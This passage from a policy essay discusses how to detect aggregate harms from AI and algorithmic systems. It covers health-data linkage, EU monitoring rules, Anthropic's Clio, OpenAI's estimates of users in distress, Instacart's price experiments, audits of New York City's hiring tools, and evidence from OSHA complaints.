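The number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, but the share of relevant conversations that were harmful fell from 60% to 33%, which makes the trajectory *mitigating*. To allow for error, the researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and simulated many combinations. They reported weights of 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. With these inputs, the rate falls in about 82% of simulations and rises in about 14%. The weight for mitigating is lower than 82% because the method deliberately treats disagreement between simulations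 as a reason to abstain.

The estimates of harm depend on weak evidence. OpenAI's percentages come from test conversations that it chose because they were challenging, so ordinary conversations may well go better and the true totals may be far below 2.4 and 4 million. Mengesha and colleagues argue that such errors matter less for a trend, because they cancel out if they are the same in both years. That is reasonable if ordinary conversations improved as much as the difficult ones, and if other companies' chatbots improved as much as OpenAI's. The researchers also used the same 0.15% for both years, so their exposure trend reflects only growth in the number of users and would not show whether a larger share had begun to discuss suicide.

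The study also counts chatbot responses, not injuries, so it cannot show whether people who talk to chatbots harm themselves more often than they would have otherwise. Good responses may have helped some of them. Because the framework compares whole years, it can also miss a short-lived problem such as the sycophantic update. Still, a regulator would learn something from the study. Incident counts alone would suggest that chatbots were becoming more dangerous, while the estimates suggest that they were becoming safer per conversation even as the total number of bad responses grew.

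The framework works better where someone has to report the harm. American regulators require reports of certain crashes involving self-driving cars, and these reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. The cars' estimated mileage rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million. Reported crashes therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, and "mitigating" received a weight of 91%. But the researchers could not classify wrongful arrests from facial recognition, partly because nobody compiles the number of facial recognition searches by state and local police.

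### Finding out who uses AI

Sentinel works because pharmacies record every prescription they fill. Health agencies usually have no such record of AI use to consult. People may not know that the software they use contains AI, so asking them gives unreliable answers, which make harms harder to find. If half of the comparison group in the worked example used the system without knowing it, the group's rate would be 11 in 1,000 instead of 10, and the study would need about 178,000 people in each group instead of 43,000.

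Some recent proposals would make more of this information public. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the public lacks information about several areas of AI, including the effects of models after release, and argued that well-designed policy could make more of it available. They also suggested that a company's number of users could determine whether a rule applies to it, which would require someone to find out that number. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues argued that surveys and data from AI providers are needed for harms that are too diffuse or private for people to report. They also suggested a targeted duty to disclose the use of facial recognition.

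The companies already hold much of this data. If they published monthly numbers of users by region, age group and model version, researchers could make many of the comparisons described above without identifying anyone. They could check, for instance, whether hospital stays rose faster in regions where a new system spread faster. This would be weaker evidence than a comparison between individuals, because the extra patients might not be the people who used the system.

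### Linking AI use to health and work records

To compare individuals, somebody has to know both who used the system and what happened to them, which seriously threatens privacy. A leaked list of psychiatric patients and their chatbot habits could ruin lives, and workers might fear that their employer would see how much they relied on an assistant or what they asked it.

Sentinel partly addresses the privacy concern, because its partners keep their own records. Under the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*, they normally return only totals. If a question requires data on individuals, they remove names, addresses and other direct identifiers. Bradley and colleagues did not need the patients' consent, because they used de-identified data for public health surveillance.

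An American insurer holds both a patient's prescriptions and their hospital diagnoses. With AI, one organisation knows who used the chatbot and another knows who went to hospital, so neither can compare the two on its own. Both could replace each person's name with the same code and send the coded records to a third body for matching, although a detailed record can identify someone even without a name. The third body would not need to see any conversations, since hours of use and model version would be enough to answer many questions.

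A regulator could instead ask volunteers to share their data. Consent makes this easier to defend, but people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and finding 43,000 willing users and as many non-users would be expensive. The problem is smaller for a tool that a hospital or employer runs itself, since that organisation may already hold both sets of records and could answer a regulator's question much as Sentinel's partners do.

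### Deciding what to measure

Illnesses are difficult to find in health data, even when, like a heart attack, they have an accepted definition and usually leave a hospital record. *Using and improving distributed data networks to generate actionable evidence* (2020) described the inability of the FDA's Sentinel system to identify enough medical conditions accurately as a critical limitation, after more than ten years of the program. Sentinel has mostly relied on insurance claims, which contain less clinical detail than doctors' notes, and its researchers are now adding fuller health records, as *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* explains. *The FDA Sentinel Real World Evidence Data Enterprise (RWE-DE)* (2024) describes a network that links such records to claims for about 25 million people.

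Many of the harms people fear from AI have no hospital code. Researchers can measure how alike essays are, but they do not agree on how much similarity is harmful. Declining judgement or growing dependence on an assistant would be even harder to define. A public body that chose the measures would make a partly political decision about which changes count as harm, and companies would have reason to dispute any measure that made their products look bad.

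Monitoring a population works better than asking for complaints when people welcome the thing that harms them. Researchers can ask people how often they saw friends last week without asking whether an app has harmed them, and someone who loves the app can answer accurately. But the survey has to include the question before the app becomes popular. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their framework will not identify new ways AI causes harm. The analyst has to name the harmful event in the monitoring question, so somebody must already have thought of it.

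## The case for making companies monitor their own systems

A company that runs a chatbot has the conversations, so it can look for harms that nobody has identified yet. It also knows which version of the model each person used and for how long, which a public body would have to ask for. The company can also change the product at once. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, whereas the painkiller Vioxx stayed on sale for about four years after a trial first linked it to heart attacks. Supporters therefore want the law to require monitoring by both developers and deployers, the organisations that use a system in their own work, such as hospitals and banks.

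### What EU law requires

The current text of *Article 72* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the provider of a high-risk system to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and, where relevant, examine how the system interacts with other AI systems.

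The word "actively" in Article 72 suggests that a complaints inbox is not enough. But providers collect the data to check that their systems still meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and human oversight. A symptom-checking app that reassured people slightly too often might stay within its declared accuracy, and Article 72 does not clearly oblige the provider to find out how many of those people reached hospital late. The article also does not apply to systems outside the high-risk category, which probably include most companion apps.

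For the most powerful general-purpose models, the matching rule is Measure 3.5 of the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Companies that sign it agree to gather information about a released model's capabilities, tendencies and effects to tell whether a "systemic risk" has become unacceptable. The code lists eleven example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, watching public forums for patterns of use, supporting academic studies, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. If the findings change a company's assessment of a risk, it must update the Model Report it sends to the AI Office.

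A company that signs the code has to monitor a few risks that the code specifies, but it chooses the rest itself. If it does not consider growing loneliness among its users a systemic risk, Measure 3.5 gives it little reason to track loneliness.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither Article 72 nor Measure 3.5 specifies a method of analysis. One company could compare hospital stays among users and non-users, another could survey user satisfaction, and both could argue that they had analysed relevant data.

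Nobody can enforce Article 72 yet, because the delay the Commission proposed in 2025 has become law. The high-risk rules will apply first to stand-alone systems, from 2 December 2027, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, which could leave makers of stand-alone systems only three months to use them. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, and by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission they had set up a single point of contact.

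The rules for general-purpose models are further along. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August. Even so, most of what the public knows about companies' monitoring still comes from what the companies choose to publish.

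### How Clio sorts conversations

The best-documented monitoring tool is Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it finds patterns in large numbers of conversations without staff reading them:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
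2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm called k-means sorts the lists into groups. The algorithm assigns each list to the nearest of a chosen number of centre points, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. The tool discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A Claude model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private information.
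5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. The tool arranges the groups into broader categories, which staff can browse on a map and colour by features such as language.

Analysing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49. When the researchers tried the tool on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, it put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

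Because the groups come from the conversations, an analyst doesn't have to guess beforehand what might be wrong. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were being used together to produce spam. The same approach could reveal an unexpected pattern in how Claude treats its users, if the pattern shows up in the text and is common enough to form a group.

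For safety investigations like this one, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check. It can link the results to accounts, and a few authorised employees may read flagged conversations. In research, staff see only the groups. A team at Imperial College London tried for two weeks and failed to identify users from research results that Anthropic was about to publish. However, in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private details from artificial medical conversations in their own copy of the tool, and they dispute that the audit rules this out.

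Clio is much better at discovering that something happens than at measuring how often. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, and may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data will also produce different groups. The 94% figure is for topics, and nobody had validated the tool's judgements about users' emotions. Anthropic advises researchers measuring how common something is to have Claude sort conversations into fixed categories, including "nothing notable".

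### How many ChatGPT users show signs of distress

The best-known figures of this kind come from OpenAI, which fixed its definitions in advance. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, estimates how many users show signs of three problems in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so even tiny percentages represent many people.

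| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show signs of more than one problem. In the suicide row, the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, but the share of users does not.

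To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and looked for matching conversations in real traffic. Because these problems are so rare, even a low error rate can distort the estimates. If 5 in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, a system that catches 4 of them and wrongly flags 3 of the other 9,995 will flag 7 users, or 0.07%. Three of those seven flags are mistakes, even though the system is right about more than 99.9% of unaffected users. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, but the announcement does not give its error rates.

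A weekly figure is also a poor guide to how many people are affected over a year. With 1.2 million people showing signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly total could range from 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they are always different people.

The percentages estimate *prevalence*, or how common each problem is among users. Without a base rate from similar people who do not use chatbots, they are not enough to establish whether ChatGPT caused any of these problems. A rise from 0.15% to 0.20% would also be hard to interpret. The model might be making people worse, or it might have become easier to confide in, so that more people told it what they were already thinking. Emotional attachment is a little different, because nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it. But some of those users might otherwise have been attached to another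 chatbot, or been just as isolated without one.

The announcement provides some evidence that companies can act on what they find. OpenAI estimates that an update to its default model, GPT-5, cut responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. These figures come from real traffic, but OpenAI wrote the guidelines, and clinicians who rated responses in a separate exercise agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI's estimates also do not show how users fared afterwards.

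Other companies have been slower to publish such data. Mengesha and colleagues note that by May 2026 Google had not released a comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

### What companies miss or keep to themselves

A company earns more when people like its product and keep coming back, and harms that users welcome encourage both. A team that watches ratings and daily use may therefore mistake such a harm for success, as OpenAI did when it tested the sycophantic update. But commercial incentives do not always determine what a company does. OpenAI has added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models, even though a user devoted to ChatGPT is presumably a good customer. Lawsuits and bad publicity also give companies reasons to look for harm, at least once the public has heard of it.

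Companies also decide what to publish. Tamkin and colleagues, who built Clio at Anthropic, write that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data, even when this would be in the public interest, because rivals could learn about their customers. Publishing can also embarrass a company. OpenAI's estimates led to headlines about a million people discussing suicide with ChatGPT. Google gave no figure for Gemini, so journalists had nothing similar to report.

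Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) concedes that the analyses AI companies publish "often answer the lab's questions" rather than those of outside researchers. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (October 2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations. About 0.51% of American conversations concerned elections or voting, and users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. These results are useful and fairly reassuring, but readers cannot know whether a company has kept less reassuring analyses private.

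Even a company willing to publish everything would see only part of what happens. Clio analyses conversations but not their consequences. When someone stops writing to a chatbot, they may have recovered, switched to a rival or gone into hospital, and the company usually can't tell which.

Slow changes are also hard to detect. Each outside study using Anthropic Insights draws a new random sample, so researchers cannot follow one person over several months. OpenAI has worked on helping ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, but only for self-harm and harm to others. This work would not cover someone who gradually became less confident in their own judgement.

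Effects that several companies' products have in common are even harder for one company to detect. If every AI assistant on the market led to extra hospital stays, a company that compared its users with everyone else would underestimate the harm, because many of the others would be using a rival's assistant. Similarly, a company might notice that its users' essays are becoming more alike, but it cannot see that they are also coming to resemble essays written with a rival's model.

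### Holdbacks, fixed measures and outside checks

Companies could learn much more about whether their systems cause harm by using randomised holdbacks. When a company releases a new version, it would keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old one for several months and compare them with everyone else. Lonely or ill people would be about equally common in both groups, so a lasting difference would probably be due to the new version. A large company easily has enough users for this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a weekly outcome from 0.15% to 0.18% of users, it would need about 287,000 people in each group, which is less than 0.04% of 800 million users.

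OpenAI's test of the sycophantic update measured approval and use. A holdback designed to find harm would have to measure something else, preferably outside the conversations, because people may confide more in one version than in another. The company could ask both groups how often they had seen friends that week. It could also measure how similar each group's essays were, to detect a loss of variety.

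A holdback compares two versions, however, so it will miss any harm that both cause equally. To measure the effect of having a chatbot at all, the company would have to withhold the product from some people, who could use a rival's instead. Like a staggered rollout, a holdback would also make some people wait for a version that may turn out to be safer, so the company would need a rule for ending the comparison early.

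To limit selective publication, a regulator could require companies to publish the same measures on a fixed schedule. The definitions would sometimes have to change. OpenAI warns that its future estimates may not be comparable with past ones because its methods are still developing. A company could apply the old and new methods to the same week's conversations and publish both results, so readers could see how much of a change came from the method. A harder problem is that a company may improve the number without helping anyone. A model that changed the subject whenever a user sounded desperate might lower the recorded rate of suicidal conversations while leaving people worse off.

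Outsiders also need to be able to check the figures. In spring 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford and Oxford and the non-profit METR design their own studies of Claude, each using about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review the work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its rules, and the researchers were free to publish unwelcome findings. The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people handed over tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves.

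This gave outsiders a say in the questions but only a limited ability to verify the answers. Anthropic chose groups it already knew, ran the analyses itself and gave the researchers only categories and totals. It removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. That was probably sensible, but the Oxford researchers could not read the conversations to check. An auditor with more access could rerun a sample of the analysis and compare the results with the conversations. If the auditor could also study the same questions using several companies' data, it could look for effects that no company can see alone.

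## The case for outside testing and audits

Outsiders can sometimes find an aggregate harm without the company's data. Many people can send a system the same request at the same time and compare the results, which someone using it alone cannot do. Supporters of outside testing want independent groups to run such comparisons routinely. They also want the law to require independent audits of systems that outsiders cannot easily test, such as hiring software.

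### The same groceries at different prices

In 2022 Instacart, which runs an American app for ordering supermarket groceries, bought Eversight, a company whose AI software runs pricing experiments. Instacart told retailers on its website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment" and that the price changes any one shopper saw were negligible. Someone who sees a box of crackers at $4.89 does not know that another shopper sees it at $3.99, and so has no reason to complain.

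Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, tested the app with two other non-profits, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, and published the results as *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025). In September 2025, 437 shoppers filled baskets from five Safeway and Target stores in four cities. Most joined by video call, while one group met in person in Washington, D.C. Everyone in each test looked for the same 18 to 20 products at the same time, took screenshots and stopped before paying. They chose pickup or gave the store's own address to keep delivery costs out of the comparison. Many submissions had missing items or showed the wrong product, so the researchers analysed only 193.

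They found that 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Whole baskets differed by about 7%. In Seattle, for example, the same groceries cost some shoppers $114.34 and others $123.93. Shoppers also fell into groups that saw identical prices for every item, which suggests software had assigned them to those prices. The people in the Washington room saw the same kind of variation, so differences in location could not explain it.

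Some discounts varied too. All the shoppers at one Washington store saw ketchup on sale for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

Instacart replied that the tests were limited, short-term and random, and that they used no personal or demographic data. It said ten retail partners were running them and that most customers saw the standard price. The researchers' results are consistent with random assignment, because age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart did not predict who paid more. But 193 people across five stores are too few to rule out small differences between groups. Instacart also said that brands advertising on the app may use data on people's behaviour to decide on discounts.

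Instacart said that retailers set their own prices, but Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had been copying Target's public prices, adding its own charge and testing how large that charge should be. Those tests had ended by the time it replied. In December 2025, Instacart stopped offering the technology that showed different shoppers different prices for the same groceries at the same time. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) also reports this change.

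### Whether random prices harm shoppers as a group

Groundwork Collaborative estimated that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, which is 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a household spends on groceries. But 7% is roughly the gap between the most expensive basket and the cheapest, so a household would pay $1,200 more only if it got the highest prices every week and was compared with one that always got the lowest. If prices are assigned randomly and reassigned often, most households' expensive and cheap weeks will largely cancel out.

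Whether shoppers as a group lost money depends on what they would have paid without the experiment. At the Seattle Safeway, 8% of shoppers saw Wheat Thins crackers at $3.99, 8% at $4.31, 22% at $4.69 and 62% at $4.89, an average of $4.73. If everyone would otherwise have paid $4.89, the experiment saved shoppers an average of 16 cents a box, and the 8% who saw the lowest price got 18% off. If the price would otherwise have been $4.59, the experiment cost shoppers an average of 14 cents a box. The researchers did not study shelf prices, so they cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

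Shoppers may object to the experiment even if the average price stays the same, because it makes prices harder to compare and a budget harder to plan. James reports a survey in which 72% of recent Instacart users did not want the company to charge people different prices for any reason.

A more serious harm could come after the experiment, when retailers use what they have learned. Instacart has advertised that Eversight can raise a store's sales by 1% to 3% and its "incremental margins", the extra profit on each additional sale, by 2% to 5%. Suppose a retailer learns that people will pay 20 cents more for crackers and raises the price for everyone, including shoppers who never took part in a test. Because everyone would see the same price, repeating the volunteers' comparison would not reveal the increase. Higher profits do not prove that shoppers lose, though, because a retailer might discover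 that a lower price attracts enough extra customers to increase profits. To find out, someone would have to compare price levels over time at stores with and without the software.

Soon after the study, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sent Instacart a formal demand for information about Eversight, according to the Reuters report in Inside Retail's *FTC reportedly probing Instacart’s controversial AI pricing tool*. In August 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on companies that use personal data to set prices without clearly disclosing it. According to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026), the practice may count as unfair or deceptive where consumers reasonably expect the price not to depend on their data. In October, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber and Walmart, to explain how they set prices. James notes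 that the orders are part of a general study and that the FTC has made no finding of wrongdoing.

New York's city council went further and voted to ban companies from using personal data to charge customers different prices, as Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports. But the ban and the FTC's proposed policy both concern personal data. If Instacart is right that its experiments used none, it is unclear whether either measure would have stopped them.

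### New York City's bias audits

A rejected job applicant cannot see how a hiring tool scored everyone else, so New York City made employers responsible for that comparison. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check its results every year for differences by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues.

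The audits report an *impact ratio* for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. American employers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from discrimination law.

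Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. According to the city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), the law requires no specific action if an audit suggests that a tool disadvantages a group, though laws against discrimination still apply.

#### Few published audits

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and disagree about whether they need an audit. Of 26 employers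 that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot interpret a missing audit because they do not know whether the employer needed one.

The published audits may also be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the first study were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market would fail that threshold, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding an audit may make financial sense. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.7 might help a rejected applicant bring a much more expensive lawsuit.

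#### Missing applicants and made-up scores

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first sixteen months. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. One audit may contain dozens of ratios for different combinations of race and sex, and a single low ratio places it in that 53%, so this finding contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to. Some of the low ratios may also be due to chance in small groups.

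A larger problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, it advanced 45 of 120 women, or 37.5%, and the impact ratio was 0.75 instead of 0.9. If it advanced all 20, the women's rate was 54%, higher than the men's. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the worst case for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely, since the missing applicants would rarely all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

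The law also lets auditors use "test data" when there are too few real applicants. About 16% of the audit reports used test data, and in some cases the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. An audit of random numbers will usually find little bias, even if the tool is biased against real applicants. Other audits pooled data from several employers, so readers often could not tell how much of it came from the company whose website they were on.

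#### Waiting for applicants to complain

The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. A complainant was supposed to give the tool's name and type and explain the suspected violation, which is difficult for someone who may not know that a tool was involved. The department handles only missing audits and notices, and refers discrimination claims to another agency.

In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. The department had received just two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY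 State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The department had only once looked for violations without a complaint. It reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had published the results. These violations were unproven, but the difference suggests that such reviews achieve little if inspectors do not know what to look for. The department had seldom consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

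Even a thorough review of those 32 companies would have missed the most likely offenders. The companies came from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. An employer that used a biased tool and published nothing would not have been on those lists.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer checks of audits. But it refused to study why so few people complained or to set up a way to find unreported violations. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It had little chance of finding such evidence, because it had only two complaints and a weak review of employers that had already come forward. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the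 department no authority to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it did. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the review agrees with DLA Piper's.

The department has since become more active in general. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), it has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division under a commissioner who took over in early 2026, and its priorities include algorithmic decision-making. The New York City Council also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how automated tools affect employees.

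Connecticut's law draws on New York's but omits the audits. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that from October 2027, employers in Connecticut will have to tell applicants about a tool, its purpose and the data it uses. Courts may consider an employer's tests for bias, but the law does not require employers to run any. The notice may help applicants who already suspect a problem, but it gives them no way to find out that a tool rejects people like them more often.

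### Audits and data access under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders a way to access a company's own data. Its strictest rules cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, the companies that run them must assess their services' "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and mental well-being. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. An independent auditor checks every year whether each company has met its obligations, and the company must publish the audit report.

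Article 40 of the Act also allows researchers to study these risks. They can use the platform's public data, and since October 2025 they have been able to apply through a national regulator for non-public data. For example, a researcher could examine how a recommendation algorithm treats different groups of users without waiting for any of them to complain.

Some of the first enforcement concerned researchers' access to data. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. The Commission has shown that it will defend researchers' rights to data, but we can't tell from these cases whether the research or the yearly audits have made anyone better off.

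The Act also has two gaps that matter for aggregate harm. First, the company makes the first assessment of its own risks, and an auditor can confirm that it followed a careful process without measuring what happened to users. Second, the rules cover a chatbot or companion app only if it qualifies as a very large platform or search engine, so the Act applies more readily to an algorithm that recommends videos than to an assistant that gives advice.

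### Old results, hidden data and paid auditors

Any test describes a system at one moment. The volunteers' prices were from September 2025, and Instacart had changed its practices by the end of the year. New York's audits can be a year old, and even a new one may use old data. Gerchick and colleagues found new 2024 reports for 13 of the 25 audits reported in 2023, and some of the new reports appeared to cover the same period as the originals.

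Frequent testing is easier for systems that anyone can use. A program could put the same thousand questions to a chatbot every week and record how often it flatters the user or endorses a bad idea. Testers who had been doing this in April 2025 could have measured the change in GPT-4o on the day of the update. But they would have had to be measuring flattery already, which OpenAI did not do in the tests it used to approve launches. A company could also recognise the test accounts and give them better answers than other users.

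Testers usually have too little inside data to explain what they find. The shoppers could see their prices but not the rule that assigned them, so they could not check Instacart's claim that no personal data was involved. New York's auditors have a similar problem. *Null Compliance* notes that most employers lease their hiring tools, and that neither they nor their auditors can typically access the vendor's software and training data.

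Outsiders also cannot see what happens to people after they use a system. A tester could find out how often a symptom-checking app wrongly tells patients to stay at home by describing thousands of invented patients to it, but only hospital records could show how many real patients arrived late as a result. Similarly, tests with invented users cannot show whether a companion app makes real people lonely. Outside testing therefore works best when the harm is visible in what the system produces. For example, testers could detect a loss of variety by having several companies' assistants revise the same set of essays, as Abdulhai and colleagues did. They would not need to ask any of the companies for data.

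The most awkward objection to formal audits is that the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. New York disqualifies auditors with a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but it allows audit fees and does not approve individual auditors. The Digital Services Act forbids fees that depend on the result and limits how many years in a row a firm may audit the same company. Auditors under either law still have reason to keep their clients happy. *Null Compliance* cites air pollution studies in which researchers found false data from third-party auditors as well as from polluters.

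Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when the race or sex of most applicants was missing. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or employers may not have published the failed audits. If every employer had to file its audits with the regulator, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, the regulator could tell the difference. Filing would not make a lenient auditor stricter, but the regulator could address that by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee on all the companies that need one.

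## Do complaints lead regulators to the harm?

New York City received two complaints about hiring tools in two years, which could mean that employers rarely broke the law or that applicants rarely knew when they did. To tell which, someone has to measure the harm separately and then count the complaints it led to. Researchers have done this for workplaces, consumer fraud and restaurants. They found that a complaint is often a good sign that something is wrong. But most victims never contact a regulator, and some groups complain much less often than others.

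### What inspectors find after a complaint

In 1975, about 70 workers at a company in Virginia turned out to have high levels of Kepone, a pesticide linked to liver damage and cancer, in their blood. A former employee had already complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law, but OSHA had given the complaint low priority and sent no inspector. After the scandal, it sent inspectors in response to almost every complaint and built up a large backlog, according to GAO's *OSHA's Complaint Response Policies* (2004). In 1996, it began handling most of the less serious complaints by phone and fax.

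GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared OSHA inspections prompted by complaints with those OSHA had planned itself, using results from 2000 and 2001. Inspectors found serious violations, meaning ones with a substantial probability of causing injury or death, at 50% of the 17,478 workplaces they visited because of a complaint and 46% of the 41,932 in planned inspections. This is a good result for complaints, because OSHA had targeted the planned inspections at workplaces with high injury rates. Industries with more injuries also tended to have more complaint inspections, though there were exceptions.

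An inspection after a complaint took 29.7 hours on average, compared with 18.1 for a planned one. For every 100 hours, inspectors therefore found fewer workplaces with serious violations by following complaints (about 1.7) than by following their own plans (about 2.6). Complaints more often concerned health hazards, which take longer to investigate because inspectors have to collect and test samples. Some complaints were mistaken, and officials said a few came from disgruntled former employees or business rivals.

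A success rate of 50% does not measure how many dangerous workplaces the complaints missed. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 workplaces are dangerous, and workers complain about 20 workplaces, of which 10 are dangerous. Half the complaints are right, but they lead the regulator to only 1% of the dangerous workplaces.

A regulator may also fail to follow up a complaint it receives. *OSHA Needs to Better Address Complaints and Referrals for Increased Worker Safety* (2023), by the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, examined 30 complaints and referrals that OSHA had not inspected. Of these, 11 met OSHA's criteria for an inspection but had no clear explanation on file. The sample is too small to give a national rate. GAO's *Fair Labor Standards Act* reports that the Department of Labor declined to pursue about 20% of wage complaints between 2014 and 2019 and did not systematically record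 why.

### Violations at work that nobody reports

To find out how much goes unreported, researchers have to measure violations without relying on workers to recognise them. Schneider, Kuhlman and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance and the Complaint Gap*, surveyed 980 hourly workers at 98 large retail and food companies in California. They asked about everyday facts, such as how many minutes of paid break a worker got on a six-hour shift, then checked the answers against the law themselves.

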